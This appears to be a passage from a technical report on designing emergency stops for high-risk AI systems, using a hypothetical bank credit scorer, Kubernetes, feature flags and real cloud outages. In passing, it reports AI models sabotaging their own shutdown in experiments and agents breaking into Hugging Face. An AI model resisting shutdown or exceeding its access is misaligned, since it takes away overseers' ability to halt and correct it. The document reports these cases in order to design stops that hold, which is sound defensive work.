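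Copies that hold an old value are harder to spot. Flag software keeps the last settings it received in each copy's memory and goes on using them if it loses contact. LaunchDarkly presents this as a strength, since customers' applications keep working through an outage of its service. But it also means that a copy that has lost contact keeps running after the manager presses the button. The bank could have each copy suspend itself when its last successful reading is, say, more than a minute old, though any outage of the flag service longer than that would then stop lending.

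Such an outage occurred on 26 August 2026, when copies of customers' software that were opening new streaming connections to LaunchDarkly met raised error rates for 12 minutes, though existing connections kept working. LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026) traced the fault to an internal configuration change. Some requests to its web application, where customers change their flags, had also been failing for about half an hour, so a manager trying to stop a service in that time might have needed more than one attempt. If the bank's copies had suspended themselves for all 12 minutes, about 720 applicants would have had to wait for an officer.

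A newly started copy that cannot reach the flag service and has no saved value uses a default that the programmer wrote into the code, as ConfigCat explains. Standard Intelligence recommends a flag named "system-active" that "defaults to true". This may refer only to the flag's normal stored value, but a programmer who followed the advice could easily write the same default into the code. Suppose the manager has stopped the bank's four copies and one of them crashes. The platform starts a replacement, which cannot reach the flag service, uses "true" and begins to score applicants. The manager believes that scoring has ended, but a faulty model is scoring a quarter of the applications. For a high-risk system, the default in the code should be "off", even though new copies will then not work whenever the flag service is down.

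The application may also be unable to carry out the stop. It can hang completely, or only in part, so that the component that fetches settings fails while the component that scores applicants keeps running. An intruder who controls the program could remove the check, or leave the "suspended" notice on the screen and keep scoring behind it. Perez recalls malware, later named Triton, that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers designed to shut the plant down, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

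An AI agent may interfere with its own stop. Perez reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers had constructed that situation, and resistance was much rarer, at about 16 percent, in another group's more realistic and harmless scenarios. The bank's scorer returns a number and has no tools it could use to interfere, so the bank does not need to plan for this risk. A provider whose system can edit files or run commands should keep the stop setting where the model cannot change it. If the program may be hung or under someone else's control, the remedy is an infrastructure-level stop.

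### Google's red button

Engineers used an application-level stop on a very large service during Google's outage of 12 June 2025 and Cloudflare's of 5 December 2025, and both companies published the timings. Neither outage involved a high-risk AI system.

The Google outage began in Service Control, the program that checks each request to Google's cloud services against policies and usage limits. On 29 May Google had added a new check to it, along with a "red button" that could switch off that part of the program. The new code was faulty, but it never ran during the rollout because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a change of that kind came through with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

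According to Google's full incident report, which Ventrata, one of its customers, reproduced as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40. Google had built this stop in advance for exactly this piece of code, yet it still took about 15 minutes to prepare and up to another 15 to reach every region. At the bank's rate, 40 minutes is 2,400 applicants. A provider that counts only the moment someone presses the button will badly underestimate how long its stop takes.

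Recovery took longer still, about two hours in most regions according to Google's preliminary report (Google, 2025). In the largest affected region, it took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had not used the usual protection, which is to make each copy wait for random, lengthening intervals before trying again. The bank would face a small version of this problem after a half-hour stop, with 1,800 applications waiting for the service to come back.

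According to Google's report, a feature flag would have let engineers turn on the new check region by region, starting with internal projects, and they would have caught the fault in staging, a test environment. Google had a red button to turn the check off in an emergency but no flag to turn it on gradually. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, calls this odd because, in its author's experience, teams build red buttons on top of feature flags.

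### Cloudflare's kill switch

At Cloudflare, the stop caused the outage. Engineers were changing the company's web firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Nobody needed the tool then, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, a control for disabling faulty firewall rules. They had used the kill switch several times before.

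Cloudflare's engineers had never used the killswitch on an "execute" rule, which triggers another group of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found nothing and failed. The error had been in the code for many years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. For those 25 minutes, websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors.

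The Cloudflare engineers had followed their written procedure, so carelessness did not cause the failure. They had used the stop successfully before, but never on this type of rule. They were attempting a very narrow stop when they took down everything around it, and a provider with separate stops for each function, customer and model version has more combinations to test. The same bug would matter less in a stop meant to halt the whole scoring service, because a crash would also end the scoring, though the application code would receive errors instead of a clear shutdown notice.

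Cloudflare's settings system sent changes to all servers within seconds. This speed makes a stop fast, but it also spreads a faulty stop widely. The company now releases most internal settings gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. When a program cannot read a new setting, it now keeps the last one that worked where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Both changes suit a company whose main aim is to keep traffic flowing. But a credit scorer that could not read a stop setting and kept its last working one would go on refusing people, and a gradual release would slow down an urgent stop.

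When the bank stops only one function, it could first switch the flag on one of its four copies, check for 10 seconds that the copy still does its other work, and then switch the remaining three. Those three would score about eight more applicants during the check, but a fault like Cloudflare's would bring down one copy instead of all four.

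## How does an infrastructure-level stop work, and how does it fail?

Engineers most often stop a system at the infrastructure level by setting the number of running copies to zero. They can also disable the model's network address, revoke its credentials, cut its network connections or turn off the machines. These methods all depend on other systems, such as the cloud company's control plane and the bank's login service, which can break down or reverse the stop.

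### What each measure leaves running

| Measure | What it ends | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Set the inference service to zero copies | All scoring by that service | The application code, the letter program, any job that loads the model itself |
| Disable a managed endpoint | Requests to that address | Other endpoints and batch jobs that use the same model |
| Revoke credentials | New access to data or services | The program, with the data and connections it already has |
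| Cut network access | Traffic to and from the service | The program, including work that needs no network |
| Remove power | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines |

Reducing the service to zero copies is the most thorough option when the bank runs the service itself, because no part of the program stays in memory. But engineers lose whatever the copies held in memory, which may include the evidence that explains the fault. If they suspect a break-in, cutting the network connection is often better, since it stops the scoring and leaves the copies available for inspection.

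A managed endpoint gives the bank less control. Some hosting services don't let customers turn an endpoint off, so engineers must delete it and recreate it later from a saved configuration. The bank can't inspect the underlying machines, so its best check is to send a test request and confirm that it fails.

Revoking credentials doesn't always cut off access immediately. Many systems check a key only when a program opens a connection, or exchange the key for a temporary token that stays valid until it expires. If the bank's tokens last an hour, a service could keep reading the customer database for most of an hour after an engineer revokes its key, and score up to 3,600 more applicants. The engineer should also close the open connections.

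Cutting the power makes sense for a system that runs on a single machine. It is a poor way to stop a system on a container platform, because the platform detects that the machine is down and starts replacement copies on other machines. A customer that rents cloud machines has no access to the power supply. It can shut down its virtual machines, but that command also goes through the control plane.

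### Scaling to zero on Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a pod, which holds one or more containers. A stored record called a Deployment sets how many pods should exist. To stop the bank's scoring service, an engineer runs a one-line command that changes this number from four to zero. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Manual Scaling for a Deployment*, the command leaves the Deployment in place, so engineers can restart the service by raising the number above zero.

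Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes what happens next:

1. The control plane marks each pod for deletion and records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away.
2. On each machine, a program called the kubelet detects the mark and starts the shutdown. If the team has defined a preparatory command, known as a preStop hook, the kubelet runs it first.
3. The main process in each container then receives a termination signal, TERM. A well-written program responds by finishing its work and exiting.
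4. Meanwhile the control plane marks the pods as not ready, and load balancers, which spread requests among the copies, stop sending them regular traffic.
5. At the deadline, any process still running receives a KILL signal, which ends it without a chance to clean up. The control plane then deletes its record of the pod.

The bank takes two seconds to score an applicant, so a healthy copy should exit about two seconds after the TERM signal. But engineers mostly need this stop when a copy is unhealthy. A program that ignores TERM runs for the full 30 seconds and may keep scoring applicants over connections the application code opened earlier. It could score 30 more applicants and run for twice the 15-second limit the bank wrote down for its test. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the 30 seconds start again.

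A grace period of 10 seconds would suit the bank better. Healthy copies would still have ample time to finish, and Kubernetes would end unhealthy ones after 10 seconds, allowing two more if the preparatory command is still running.

Teams often lengthen the period instead, for good reasons. Kubernetes' *Explore Termination Behavior for Pods And Their Endpoints* uses 120 seconds in its example. KEDA is an add-on that starts and stops copies according to the work waiting for them. Its *Scaling Deployments, StatefulSets & Custom Resources* describes delaying termination so that a copy 2.9 hours into a three-hour task can finish. If the bank did this for its nightly re-scoring, a stop issued at the start of the run could still let the faulty model score all 36,000 customers. The job should instead save its progress and exit soon after the TERM signal.

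An operator can also conclude too early that the service has stopped. Kubernetes' scaling guide suggests checking that the Deployment shows zero copies, but Kubernetes stops counting a pod as a copy once it begins to shut down, so the count can reach zero while a pod is still scoring. A list of the pods is more informative because it shows such a pod as "Terminating".

If an engineer forces the deletion of a pod stuck in that state, the control plane erases the pod's record without waiting for the machine to confirm that the program has stopped. Kubernetes displays a warning that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". The engineer's screen could then show no pods while a faulty copy kept refusing applicants. Better evidence of a shutdown comes from outside the platform, when the bank's decision records show no new scores and a test request gets no answer.

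### Automation that restarts the service

Container platforms automatically keep services in their configured state, so they can undo an emergency stop as they would any other deviation from that state.

The built-in autoscaler, which adds and removes copies as load changes, is fairly safe in this respect. Kubernetes' scaling guide warns engineers not to set the number of copies by hand on a service the autoscaler manages, because the autoscaler will override the setting. Zero is an exception, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. If someone sets the number to zero and the autoscaler's minimum is above zero, the autoscaler stops adjusting the service until a person changes one of the two numbers. The bank's stop would therefore hold, but the autoscaler might reverse an attempt to limit the damage by cutting four copies to one.

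*KEP-2021*, a Kubernetes design document, describes a newer autoscaler feature that can reduce an idle service to zero copies and start it again when work arrives. Its developers merged a new version for Kubernetes 1.36 in March 2026. Because a service with zero copies may no longer have been stopped by a person, the autoscaler records a marker whenever it scales a service to zero, and it restarts only services that have the marker.

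This seems to leave a gap. Suppose the bank's nightly re-scoring service runs this way and sits at zero copies all day. If an engineer sets it to zero at noon as a precaution, the number does not change and nothing in the design removes the marker, so the autoscaler would still start the service at midnight. The engineer would also have to disable the autoscaler.

KEDA is designed to start copies of a service when messages arrive in a queue. If the bank kept its applications in a queue, a manual stop would last only until KEDA next checked the queue. Two KEDA settings with similar names prevent this. The "paused" setting freezes the service at its current number of copies, so if an engineer applies it while four copies are running, all four keep scoring applications. The "paused-replicas" setting, with a value of zero, reduces the service to zero copies and keeps it there. The bank's emergency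 instructions should contain the exact text to enter, because people under pressure could confuse the two.

Argo CD makes a Kubernetes system match a configuration stored in Git, which records changes to files. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes a "self-heal" function, off by default, that reverses manual changes after five seconds unless the team sets another interval. With self-heal on, the bank's four copies would start again five seconds after the engineer stopped them. With it off, the copies would stay stopped until a colleague saved an unrelated change to the configuration. Argo CD might then apply the whole file, including the line that sets the number of copies to four.

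The engineer could instead change the number of copies to zero in Git, which makes the stop last. But by default, Argo CD may take up to three minutes to pick up the change, long enough for 180 applicants at the bank's rate. The sensible order is to turn off automatic updates, set the copies to zero, and then record the zero in Git.

Software that manages a service can restart it after administrators deliberately stop it, even during routine maintenance. GitLab's program for managing its developer software on Kubernetes was restoring components that administrators had scaled to zero for backups. *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* records GitLab's fix. Such a restart may come minutes or hours after the stop command, so an engineer who stops a service needs to keep watching it.

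### When the control plane is down

Every command in the previous two sections goes through the control plane. Cloud companies try to keep customers' programs running even when the control plane fails. This improves availability but can leave a customer with a running model and no way to stop it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, had a failure of this kind in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A slow copy of an updating program replaced the current address plan with an old one. A second copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in that region.

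Virtual machines that were already running remained healthy throughout. The systems for controlling them did not:

| What failed | Pacific time |
|---|---|
| Sign-in to the AWS console with ordinary user accounts | 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. |
| The service that issues temporary credentials | 11:51 p.m. to 1:19 a.m., and 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. |
| Opening a support case | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. |
| Starting containers and changing the size of clusters | 11:45 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. |

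AWS also lost the ability to shut down some virtual machines or otherwise change their state. Its management system must hold a lease on a physical server to make these changes to the machines on it, and the leases gradually expired because renewing them required DynamoDB.

Suppose the bank had hosted its scorer there and the model had begun wrongly refusing applicants at midnight. An engineer who was not already signed in might have been unable to reach the controls until 1:25 a.m., by which time the service would have scored another 5,100 applicants. This is a worst case, since AWS reports an increased rate of sign-in failures, so repeated attempts might have succeeded sooner.

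The outage would also have made a stop hard to undo. If the engineer had scaled the service to zero at midnight, the bank might not have been able to start new copies until 2:20 p.m., by which time 51,600 applications had arrived. During a platform outage, it is therefore safer to leave the copies running and cut the traffic to them, provided the bank can cut it from equipment outside the affected region.

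A backup in another region helps only if it does not depend on the same components. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplies account data sent it invalid responses. A bank whose emergency plan was to ask AWS for help would have been stuck for almost three hours.

The bank can create the same weakness in its own systems. If the manager's stop button and the engineers' console both use the bank's single sign-on, one login fault disables both, much as Cloudflare's security systems kept its staff from reaching their repair tools. If the emergency control is a web page on the same platform as the scorer, it goes down when the platform does. The infrastructure-level stop therefore needs a separate login and separate hosting.

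One way to reduce the dependence is to give the service credentials that expire after, say, 10 minutes unless a separate system renews them. Someone can then stop the service by ending the renewals, and the service also loses its access if the renewal system fails. This happened by accident during the AWS outage, when machines in Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not renew their credentials and some customers' systems became unavailable. In the midnight example, this could limit the damage to about 600 applicants, provided the scorer cannot work without the credentials. However, every outage of the credential service longer than 10 minutes would also stop lending.

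A provider can check its plan against real failures. AWS commits to publish a summary of any event that has broad customer impact and in which a significant percentage of control-plane requests fail, and to keep the summary available for at least five years.

### Work that continues in other systems

Bad results can remain in use after a successful stop. The letter program is one example, but stored scores are easier to overlook. Suppose the bank keeps each score for 30 days and a separate credit card program uses it to set spending limits. After engineers stop the scorer, the card program keeps cutting limits based on the wrong scores. The stop procedure should list every program that reads the scores and include a way to invalidate scores produced since the fault began.

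The application code must also handle an infrastructure-level stop. An application-level stop sends it a clear suspension notice, but when the service has no copies left, the code gets a connection error or no answer at all. In either case, it must queue the submitted application for an officer and must not send it to a forgotten copy of the model in a second region.

### Models that belong to another company

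A provider may build a high-risk system around a model that it does not host. Suppose the bank's scorer uses a language model run by another company to read applicants' income from their payslips. The bank sends requests to that model through an API, an interface between programs. It cannot shut down every running copy of the model or inspect the machines, so its infrastructure-level stop is to cut the connection or disable its API key.

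Disabling the key at the model company blocks every program that uses it, including any the bank has forgotten. However, the bank must be able to log in to that company's website, and it does not control how quickly the change takes effect. Cutting the connection on the bank's own side works even if the model company's systems are down, but it misses any program whose traffic takes another route. The bank should cut the connection first and then disable the key.

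The bank also has to decide in advance how narrow the stop can be. If a software company uses one key for twenty client banks, disabling that key cuts off all twenty. With a separate key for each bank, the company could stop the service for just one.

Neither measure recalls a request that the model company has already received. The company may still process the payslip, charge for it and keep the data for as long as the contract allows. The bank's scorer must not treat the missing income as zero, because that would refuse people with good salaries. Some applications also switch to a second company's model when the first does not answer, and the bank may never have tested that model on payslips. Engineers need to disable this fallback as part of the stop.

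The model company can also end the service without asking the bank, as Anthropic did to its customers in June 2026. The bank's process should then reach the same safe state as when a manager presses the stop button. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement with such suppliers, so the bank has a reason to agree with them on notice periods and on how quickly a disabled key must stop working.

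### Access control and false alarms

If an attacker triggers the bank's infrastructure-level stop, each hour it lasts leaves 3,600 applicants waiting, and a broad stop might also shut down other services. Mistakes probably cause more false activations than attacks do. For example, an engineer might run a command on the live system that was meant for the test system.

The bank can limit both risks by restricting what each account can do. Kubernetes lets administrators give an account permission to change a service's number of copies and nothing else. But that permission covers any number, so its holder could also restart a faulty model. A small separate program can hold the permission and offer its users a single action, setting the scoring service to zero copies. The bank could then safely give loan managers access to the infrastructure-level stop, which would also help it meet Article 14's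 requirement that the people overseeing the system be able to stop it.

One person should be able to stop the service, but two should have to agree to restart it. This is because an unnecessary stop delays loans, while a premature restart lets the system wrongly refuse them again.

Safeguards that suit ordinary changes can get in the way of a stop. Kubernetes' scaling guide shows a command that changes the number of copies only if the current number matches an expected value, which prevents colleagues from overwriting each other's changes. This check is useful in a restart, where an operator might raise the number to four only if it is zero, but it is dangerous in a stop. If the autoscaler had raised the number from four to six during a busy hour, a stop command that expected four would fail and leave all six copies running.

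Short-lived credentials create a similar conflict. They limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but an engineer may be unable to get a new one during an outage like AWS's. I would keep one long-lived emergency key outside the normal login system, limit it to stopping the service, and have every use alert several people. Someone who stole it could stop the service needlessly but could not change the model or read customers' data.

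### Stopping AI agents

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so an infrastructure-level stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. On Kubernetes, for example, an agent's program might ignore the TERM signal but could not ignore KILL.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this includes restricting the agent's network access and its communications with the model infrastructure when necessary.

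Organisations may need to cut off both the model and the network because an agent consists of a model that chooses the next step and a program that carries it out. If engineers cut off only the model, the agent makes no new decisions, but a script it started earlier keeps running. If they cut off only the network, the agent can still change files on its own machine. To stop all activity, they also have to shut down the environment the agent runs in.

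The NCSC advises organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software. It recommends running the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model separately where possible, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them.

The advice also recommends giving each agent its own identity, with credentials limited to its task. This makes it easier to stop the agent without cutting off anyone else. If an agent uses an engineer's account, revoking its access also locks out the engineer, just when the bank needs them. The NCSC lists what an agent may hold, including API keys, permissions granted by users, keys for logging in to other machines, and open sessions. A provider can use the same list to check that it has revoked everything.

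Earlier NCSC guidance, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, called on teams to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. Neither article mentions a maximum stopping time. The NCSC intends to replace the August advice with formal guidance.

A provider that sets its own time limit for a stop should state exactly when the clock starts and what must have stopped when time runs out. The bank's 15-second limit runs from the stop command to the last score. For an agent, a limit that covered only the model's output would not cover any script the agent had already started.

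After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research cluster runs that could execute code. The company is also raising security standards for its training and evaluation environments, and reports that this work has been costly and has delayed its research.

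## What is a safe state, and when does stopping itself cause harm?

The AI Act leaves each provider to define in advance the safe state that a stop must reach, in which the halted system and the process around it cause no further harm. "No longer running" is a poor definition because the bank's letters would still go out after the system stopped, and an insulin pump can become dangerous by stopping.

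ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), an international specification on keeping AI systems under control, defines a safe state as one without "unwanted consequences or loss of control", now or later. If we read this definition literally, stopping the bank's system could never produce a safe state, because the delay to applicants' loans would be an unwanted consequence. A provider therefore has to name the harms that the stop must end and the lesser harms that the provider accepts, such as a day's delay.

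The specification also counts uncertain states as unsafe. If nobody at the bank can tell whether the letter program is holding its letters, the bank has not reached a safe state, even if it later finds that no letters went out. A system that can't receive or carry out commands is also unsafe. A scoring service that has hung and produces nothing looks stopped, but it could start working again.

### What must be true after the halt

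Five conditions cover most of what the hypothetical credit scorer needs in a definition of its safe state. Someone should be able to check each condition from outside the stopped service.

| Condition | At the bank | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No new outputs | No copy of the model scores anyone, including in the nightly job | The decision records show no new scores, and a test request fails |
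| No pending outputs leave | The letter program holds every unsent letter | The number of letters sent stops rising |
| No action is half finished | Each application has a complete record or a place in the queue | A search finds no partial records |
| The people affected know | Officers see the suspension, and applicants with doubtful decisions hear from the bank | The bank has a record of each notice |
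| The fallback process is running | Officers are deciding the urgent applications | Their first decisions appear in the records |

Suppose the fault begins at noon and the manager stops scoring at 12:40, after the model has scored 2,400 applicants. The letter program has sent the first 1,500 decisions and is holding the other 900. Holding those letters protects 900 people, but someone among the 1,500 may still give up a house or take a more expensive loan tomorrow because of a wrong refusal. The bank therefore needs to write to those 1,500 applicants before it can call the state safe.

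The order of the stops matters too. If an engineer stops the scorer first and needs five minutes to find the control for the letters, another 300 letters go out. In the opposite order, the same delay produces 300 more scores, which the bank can discard. A good general rule is to block the irreversible step first, except in a break-in, when the scorer may be leaking customers' data while the engineer stops the letters. Ideally, one command would stop both.

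The letter program also needs a sensible default for when it loses contact with the rest of the system. Perez quotes an 1898 railway rule book that covers a similar case. Crews clipped detonators, which were small explosive charges, to the rail as a warning. If a driver ran over one and no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The bank could likewise have the program send letters only while it can read a current "release" setting. A failure of the settings store would then delay the letters, which is a minor harm.

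A safe state must also last. In July 2013 a crew parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. They set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. A fire broke out in that locomotive, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on securing a train after it has stopped.

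The provider should therefore ask what the halted state depends on, and whether someone responding to the emergency might switch that off. At the bank, the hold on the letters might be stored as a value in the scoring service's database. An engineer who shut down the database to contain the fault could then cause the letters to be sent.

### The fallback process

The fallback process is how the work gets done while the system is stopped, usually by people. A technical file can easily include the line "officers will decide applications manually" without any check that there are enough officers. If an officer needs 10 minutes to decide a loan application without a score, a bank that receives one application a second would need 600 officers working at all times to keep up. With 30 officers, it would decide 180 applications an hour, or 5 percent of those it receives.

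After a two-hour stop, 6,840 of the 7,200 new applications would still be waiting. If the restarted service can score two a second while new ones arrive at one a second, it needs almost two hours to clear the queue. In practice, the bank's fallback is therefore a queue with a rule that puts some applicants first, such as those with a house purchase due that week. The file should state how long the bank can run this way and when it must stop accepting applications.

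An older scoring model could handle the volume as a fallback, but it would still be scoring people, so it needs its own documentation and stop mechanism.

Some systems have no fallback unless someone builds one beforehand. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restore the supply immediately, because the plants need days to recover. Stopping the agent is still right in such a case, but the safe state depends on reserves outside the AI system.

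### An insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose. An error that delivers too much insulin can quickly cause dangerously low blood sugar, while a patient who gets none can become seriously ill within hours.

The US FDA's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment based on a patient's measurements. According to the consultancy RegDesk, it defines a "fallback mode" as the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. The idea is also useful for Article 14, because a designer who has to name the next mode must specify more than "off".

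For the pump, that mode might be a fixed background dose that a doctor has set in advance, with an alarm. This works well if the dosing program crashes, but less well if the sensor is faulty. If the sensor has been reading too high, the patient already has too much insulin, and it is safer to suspend delivery for a while, though suspending it all night would be dangerous. A safe state for this device therefore needs a time limit and a manual glucose measurement, and clinicians have to help define it.

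If the dosing program runs on a remote server, an infrastructure-level stop that cuts the network must also leave the pump with a dose stored on the device. Perez describes a common arrangement in chemical plants, where the loss of power or signal itself moves the process toward its safe state. A pump should likewise change mode when it loses contact, without waiting for a command.

Whether stopping a system causes harm depends partly on how autonomous it is. In AESIA's insulin example, a doctor approves each dose, so if the system stops, the doctor works out the next dose without a proposal. AESIA's demand for "immediate deactivation" does little harm there. A pump that doses by itself would need a fallback mode for immediate deactivation to be safe.

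### An agent in the middle of a transaction

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task with several steps can leave things in a bad state. Suppose the bank adds an agent that moves a customer's €10,000 loan from another lender. It opens the new loan, pays off the old one, and cancels the old monthly payment. Stopping it after the first step leaves the customer with two loans, and stopping it after the second leaves the monthly payment running for a debt that no longer exists.

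The standard database protection against this is the atomic operation, which ISO/IEC's specification defines as one that a system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. The bank can group changes to its own records into one atomic operation, so that a stop cancels all of them or none. It can't include the payment to the other lender, because no single database covers both banks. To reverse that payment, someone would have to ask for the money back, which takes time and may fail.

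The provider should therefore decide before launch, for each step, whether a stop there means finishing the task or undoing it. An ordinary program or a person should then finish or undo the task, since the agent may be the source of the fault. The agent's software also needs to record each step before and after it happens. If the record shows that a payment was about to leave but not that it left, the payment's state is uncertain and therefore unsafe. Staff must check with the other lender before retrying, because repeating the payment could send €10,000 twice.

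Some steps cannot practically be reversed. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Unwinding completed trades is slow and costly, and it never fully restores the old position. Defining a safe state cannot undo these steps, so the designer has to put a delay or a human approval before them. The bank's 15-minute hold on letters is a simple example of such a delay.

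### What machine builders already know

Engineers have written rules for stopping machines for decades. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, requires that an emergency stop halt a machine without creating additional hazards, and that the operator not have to think about the consequences of pressing the button. The designer must therefore work out in advance how a stop will affect letters, doses and half-finished payments, so that the bank's manager can press the button immediately.

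The standard also notes that some equipment may have to keep running during a stop. One example is a magnetic chuck, which holds a metal part in place while a machine works on it and could release the part if it lost power. The bank's equivalents are the queue, the decision records and the hold on the letters. An infrastructure-level stop that shuts down everything in the bank's cloud account would stop these too.

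Another rule is that a single human action must start the emergency stop. The bank's manager has to take two, pressing the button and then confirming. Machine builders instead guard against accidental presses with a shroud around the button. The bank could drop the confirmation and put the button well away from the everyday controls, accepting an occasional needless stop.

IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines (IEC, 2021), defines three ways a machine can stop. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describe them in similar terms. Each way of stopping has a rough counterpart in software.

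| Category | On a machine | Nearest counterpart for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove the power at once | Kill every copy with no time to finish |
| 1 | Stop under control, then remove the power | Scale to zero copies with a grace period |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | An application-level stop, after which the service stays up but refuses work |

The normal Kubernetes command for an infrastructure-level stop is closer to category 1 than to category 0, because each copy of the program gets time to finish. Revoking a key fits none of the three categories, because the program keeps running.

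The application-level stop corresponds to category 2, which machine builders do not accept for emergencies. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) allowed only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and ISO's summary of the current edition lists the same two. A motor that still has power could move again, just as a running scorer could resume if its flag changed. Neither standard governs credit scoring, but this risk is a good engineering reason to have a second stop outside the application.

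The comparison with machines fails in two important places. A machine that loses power coasts briefly until friction stops it, and Schneider Electric warns people to stay clear until then. Nothing slows the bank's letter program down, and the credit card program could use a bad score for up to 30 days.

The other difference is that an emergency button latches, or stays pressed until someone releases it by hand. ISO requires that no start command take effect until then. A flag or a number of copies is only a stored value, which the self-healing software described earlier can overwrite within seconds. To test a service against the ISO rule, a provider can stop it, leave the automation on for an hour and check that nothing has restarted.

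### Perez's four paradigms

Perez sorts stops into four types by what makes each one difficult. The types also differ in who may order the stop and what that person needs to know.

| Paradigm | Example | What makes stopping hard | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Someone has to decide to press the button | Anyone present |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | A sudden stop can cause the accident | Trained operators, regulators and courts |
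| Networked | Railway | Stopping one train affects the others | Passengers, drivers and controllers, each in part |
| Agentic | AI agent with tools | Halting one part leaves others running, and the agent may work around the stop | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each in part |

A real system can combine several types, and Perez does not treat them as a strict ranking. The insulin pump is mostly a sequenced case. The bank's scorer is a networked case because other programs act on its scores, although to the manager, who sees one button, it looks like the escalator. It lacks the fourth type's main feature, the ability to plan or resist. The refinancing agent has features of all four types, so its documentation has to be longer.

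The railway also shows why people need to be told that a stop request has registered. On modern trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where leaving the train is safer. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but they saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

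If a manager presses the stop button and sees no result, they will probably press it again and ask several engineers to shut things down. The screen should therefore show the status of each part of the safe state separately, for example "scoring stopped, letters not yet held".

### Restarting

The law gives little guidance on restarting, as Perez's survey showed, but aviation offers a good model. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 after two crashes, acting on preliminary evidence before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly. The regulator had set no return date, and the return depended on evidence that the risk was gone, not on the end of the accident investigations.

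The bank should set its conditions in the same way. "Resume after an hour if there are no further complaints" is a bad condition, because a stopped scorer generates no new refusals to complain about. A better condition requires engineers to know which applicants the fault affected, the repaired model to give acceptable results on those applications, and the stop to work again. A full explanation of the fault can come later.

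As evidence for these decisions, staff should keep the model version, the settings, the inputs and scores since the fault began, and the time of each command. If they suspect a break-in, they should also save the copies' memory before shutting them down. If they first block the letters and take the stored scores out of use, spending a few extra minutes copying the memory does applicants little harm, unless data is leaking out. Records that the service writes continuously to separate storage survive the shutdown either way.

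The two people who approve the restart should be responsible for different things. At the bank, an engineer can sign off that the fault is fixed, and a lending manager can sign off that the queue, the letters and the officers are ready. If a software company supplies the scorer, only that company can vouch for the model, but the bank still decides whether to use it. Perez notes that a party that profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it. Profit is also a reason to restart early, so neither approver's bonus should depend on the number of loans.

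Under ISO's rule, resetting an emergency stop must permit a restart but not cause one. The 2006 edition also required someone to reset each pressed button where it was pressed and, on machines with a pull-rope, to inspect along the whole rope before resetting to find out why it had been pulled. The bank can follow the reset rule by treating its two stops separately. Engineers start the four copies while the application-level flag is still off, check that the right model version is running, and only then let the manager turn the flag on.

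Traffic should return in stages, as access to Anthropic's withdrawn models did. The bank could first run the repaired model on the 2,400 applications from the faulty period, which takes 20 minutes at two a second, and then send it a tenth of new applications.

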